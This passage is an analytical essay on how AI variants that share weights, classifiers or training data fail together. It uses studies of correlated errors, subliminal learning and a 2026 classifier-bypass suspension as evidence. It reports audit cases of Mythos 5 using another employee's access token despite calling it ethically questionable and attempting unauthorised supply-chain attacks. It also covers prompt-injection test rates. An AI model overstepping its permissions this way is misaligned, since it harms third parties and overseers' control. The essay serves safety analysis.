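Such an estimate could still be too low for deliberate misuse. The formula treats failures as chance events, whereas an attacker searches for requests that defeat every safeguard. A classifier and a model both judge a person's purpose largely from the same words, so a well-disguised request may get past both.

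### Independent programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to keep β close to zero by having separate teams write the same program and putting the outputs to a vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

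Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

The programmers had not copied from each other, but they tended to go wrong in the same places, sometimes through different mistakes, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Separating developers therefore doesn't remove every common cause of failure, since part of the cause is in the task itself. Voting still helped, because far more inputs caused one program to fail than caused several to fail, but it was much less reliable than one would expect from multiplying the individual failure rates.

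### Correlated errors in language models

Language models have more in common than those 27 programs did, because their developers use similar designs and much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. It used the published results of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

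The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models guessing among them would pick the same one a third of the time. On average, they picked the same one 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, guessing would give about 13% agreement, and the models reached 42%.

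Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other's family. More surprisingly, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who used these two models to check each other would have got almost no independent checking, and would not have known this from the company names.

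Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. On Helm, after adjusting for accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it raised agreement by nearly 7 points, and having the same architecture added almost 8 more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even when their companies and architectures differed.

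Wrong official answers may explain part of this last pattern. If a question's official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared error. The study measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong, so its percentages are not values of β. They are most relevant to a system that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. When both models are wrong, such a system would miss 60% of the errors at Helm's average rate, compared with a third if the wrong answers were random.

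#### Models that grade their relatives

The same problem arises when one model marks another's answers. A model that gets a question wrong will give credit for the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and found that these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, with some of the largest errors for models from the judge's own company. The judges also marked down models better than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

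Developers rely heavily on models as judges when they test variants. In its behavioural audit of Mythos 5, Anthropic used two models as investigators, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself. Mythos Preview, an earlier relative, judged the results from both. Anthropic found no case in which switching investigators would have reversed a significant result, but this check provides little evidence about the judge, which was the same throughout. Outside comparisons somewhat reduce the dependence on Anthropic's own models. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a smaller set of tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the investigators.

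#### Many employers, one rejection

Correlated errors can also harm people who never chose a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers rank real CVs and each interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none.

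Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, and sensible human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections. It does show that someone who applies to 20 companies using different models can receive something closer to one independent decision than to 20.

### Traits hidden in training data

Two models can share a trait because one was trained on the other's output, even if the trait never appears in that output. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this and named it subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal afterwards, the student sometimes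 chooses cats.

In the original experiments, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also appeared in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later reproduced it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher model trained to behave badly could pass on some of its misalignment through numbers, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations.

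The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation explains why the base model matters. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any piece of text, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about

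ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ and get η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any text, including lists of numbers, either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is different and the argument no longer works.

This proof covers small changes and the imitation of exact outputs, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be in a real product. The title of the 2026 paper also poses a direct challenge by describing subliminal learning as a by-product of training through LoRA's thin matrices. If that is right, training all the weights might pass on much less. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the explanation is hard to check for the GPT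 models where the effect was first found.

The danger is greatest when a developer uses one variant's answers to train another variant built on the same base model. Removing every harmful answer from the training text may not be enough, because the trait isn't in any single answer. A smaller tier distilled from a larger model should be less likely to pick up a trait this way, because the two start with different weights. It can still learn bad behaviour that appears openly in the larger model's answers.

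### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same time, for reasons that were only partly technical. It had released both variants on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

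On Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that both models were now under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included the company's own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

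Anthropic obeyed but argued that the bypass was minor. In the company's own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but there was some outside support for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk in it that other public models didn't also present.

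On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to a single new filter, which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had reviewed.

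#### The technical cause and the legal cause

The technical cause was a gap in Fable's classifiers. The gap did not affect Mythos in the same way, because Anthropic had already relaxed the cybersecurity classifiers for the partners using Mythos, so they did not need a bypass.

The gap was probably narrow even within Fable. Anthropic says the reported bypass reached only the safety margin, which consists of requests that are likely harmless but that its classifiers block as a precaution. A universal jailbreak would have been much more serious.

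A government order that named both Fable and Mythos stopped Mythos even though nothing in it had failed. The order banned only some users, but the access system couldn't separate Americans from foreigners, so everyone lost access. The shared weights may be why the government named both models, but its letter did not explain its concern. The order would have stopped both models even if they had been unrelated. Opus 4.8 stayed online although, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same vulnerabilities.

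Splitting the model into access tiers probably helped the recovery. Mythos was available to a short list of known organisations, so officials could approve its return without settling what to do about Fable's anonymous public users. If Anthropic had offered everyone one version on the same terms, the defenders might also have had to wait until July.

Government action can also restrict access to several models at once, even if they share no technical components. On the day Mythos returned, OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, it was restricting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. O'Brien puts the number of approved customers at about 20. A company that had bought access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in case of a technical failure could have been unable to use the newest model from each at the same time.

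### Misaligned behaviour and shared weights

Variants that share weights also share behavioural tendencies, because the weights determine what the model does at every step of a task. A gap in a classifier affects only the variants that use that classifier. Anthropic relied on shared tendencies when it inferred Fable 5's alignment from its tests of Mythos 5. This avoided a second full assessment, but it also means that any bad tendency found in Mythos should be assumed to exist in Fable.

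To account for fallback, Anthropic also ran a smaller check with Fable's safeguards on, covering about 440 investigations in which the investigator tried to get help with misuse. Fable fell back to Opus in more than half of the transcripts. Overall, Fable was less open to misuse than Opus 4.8. Because the check used only scenarios designed to draw out misuse, it is better evidence about misuse than about what the model does on its own initiative.

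An example from Anthropic's main audit suggests what might get past the classifiers. Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent and had to submit a change to some shared software, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. The task didn't involve biology or an attack on a computer, so Fable might have done the same thing without the classifiers stopping it.

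Hacking is easier for classifiers to recognise. In July 2026 AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tested several AI agents on cybersecurity challenges with some safety filters disabled. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison, reports 122 attempts and 19 instances in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on. It created an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. Fable was running the same weights that month. Its classifiers might well have interrupted the attempt, but the model would have had the same tendency to make it.

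In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biologists, has the same weights as Astra, so the result is relevant to any laboratory that connects the model to its computers, even though the test did not involve biology. The result applies less directly to GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI trained that model further, partly to keep it within its permitted scope.

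OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives a more favourable picture, reporting that in the company's own alignment tests Astra was, on the whole, less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve on average and get worse at one kind of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. This matters for new variants, which are often used in new settings even when they reuse existing weights.

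OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to serious harm. Vetting customers mainly addresses malicious use, so unauthorised actions need their own safeguards, in the model's weights or in limits on what it can access.

### The benefits of sharing

A shared component can spread a repair as well as a fault. When Anthropic trained version 5.2 to stay inside its sandbox more often, both Fable and Mythos improved because they share the same weights. With two unrelated models, the company would have had to find and correct the tendency to leave the sandbox in each, and might have missed it in one.

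Shared safeguards work the same way. Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in material it reads, such as a web page. In 129 test environments for web browsing, hidden instructions succeeded against Mythos 5 in 6.5% of attempts with the safeguards then in use. Anthropic wrote new safeguards and the rate fell to zero, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with success in up to about 2% of similar environments. The same safeguards also protected Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older model with different weights, reducing its rate from 24.7% to about 1.2% with thinking enabled.

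Developers can also reuse test results. Anthropic measured the resistance of Mythos 5's weights to prompt injection and credited Fable 5 with the same improvement, without repeating the full test set. Testers can then focus on what differs between the variants, such as the classifiers and the fallback.

Sharing a base model saves a lot of money because the developer pays for pretraining only once. If the base model was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, training a variant on 1 billion more takes roughly 1/20,000 as much computation as pretraining a second model of the same size. The developer can spend some of the savings on finding faults in the base model, which benefits every variant.

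Sharing a base model makes failures larger but not necessarily more common. Suppose each base model has a 10% chance of a serious fault each year, and a developer sells five variants.

| | One shared base | Five separate bases |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty variants per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one variant is faulty | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that all five are faulty | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

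The last line assumes that separate bases fail independently, but evidence on language models suggests this is too optimistic. A shared base leaves the developer less to repair but makes customers more likely to lose everything at once.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how people use the variants. If a bank uses one variant and a hospital another, neither relies on the other's model, and a shared base adds little risk beyond that of a simultaneous failure. If the hospital uses the second variant to check the first, or as a backup when the first is withdrawn, a shared base undermines the check or backup, because both variants can fail together. A check that works in a different way would be better. For example, a pharmacy system that rejects any dose above a fixed limit shares no training data with the model that suggested the dose.

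Repairs to shared components need some caution too, because a bad one can spread to every variant that uses the component. The classifier that allowed Fable to return in July also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The new browsing safeguards were very effective for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6, but on Opus 4.8 without extended thinking they let through one attack in 1,290 attempts, where the old ones had let through none. That difference may be chance. A developer that installs a change on one variant and watches it for a few days before updating the rest can catch some mistakes while they affect only that variant's customers.
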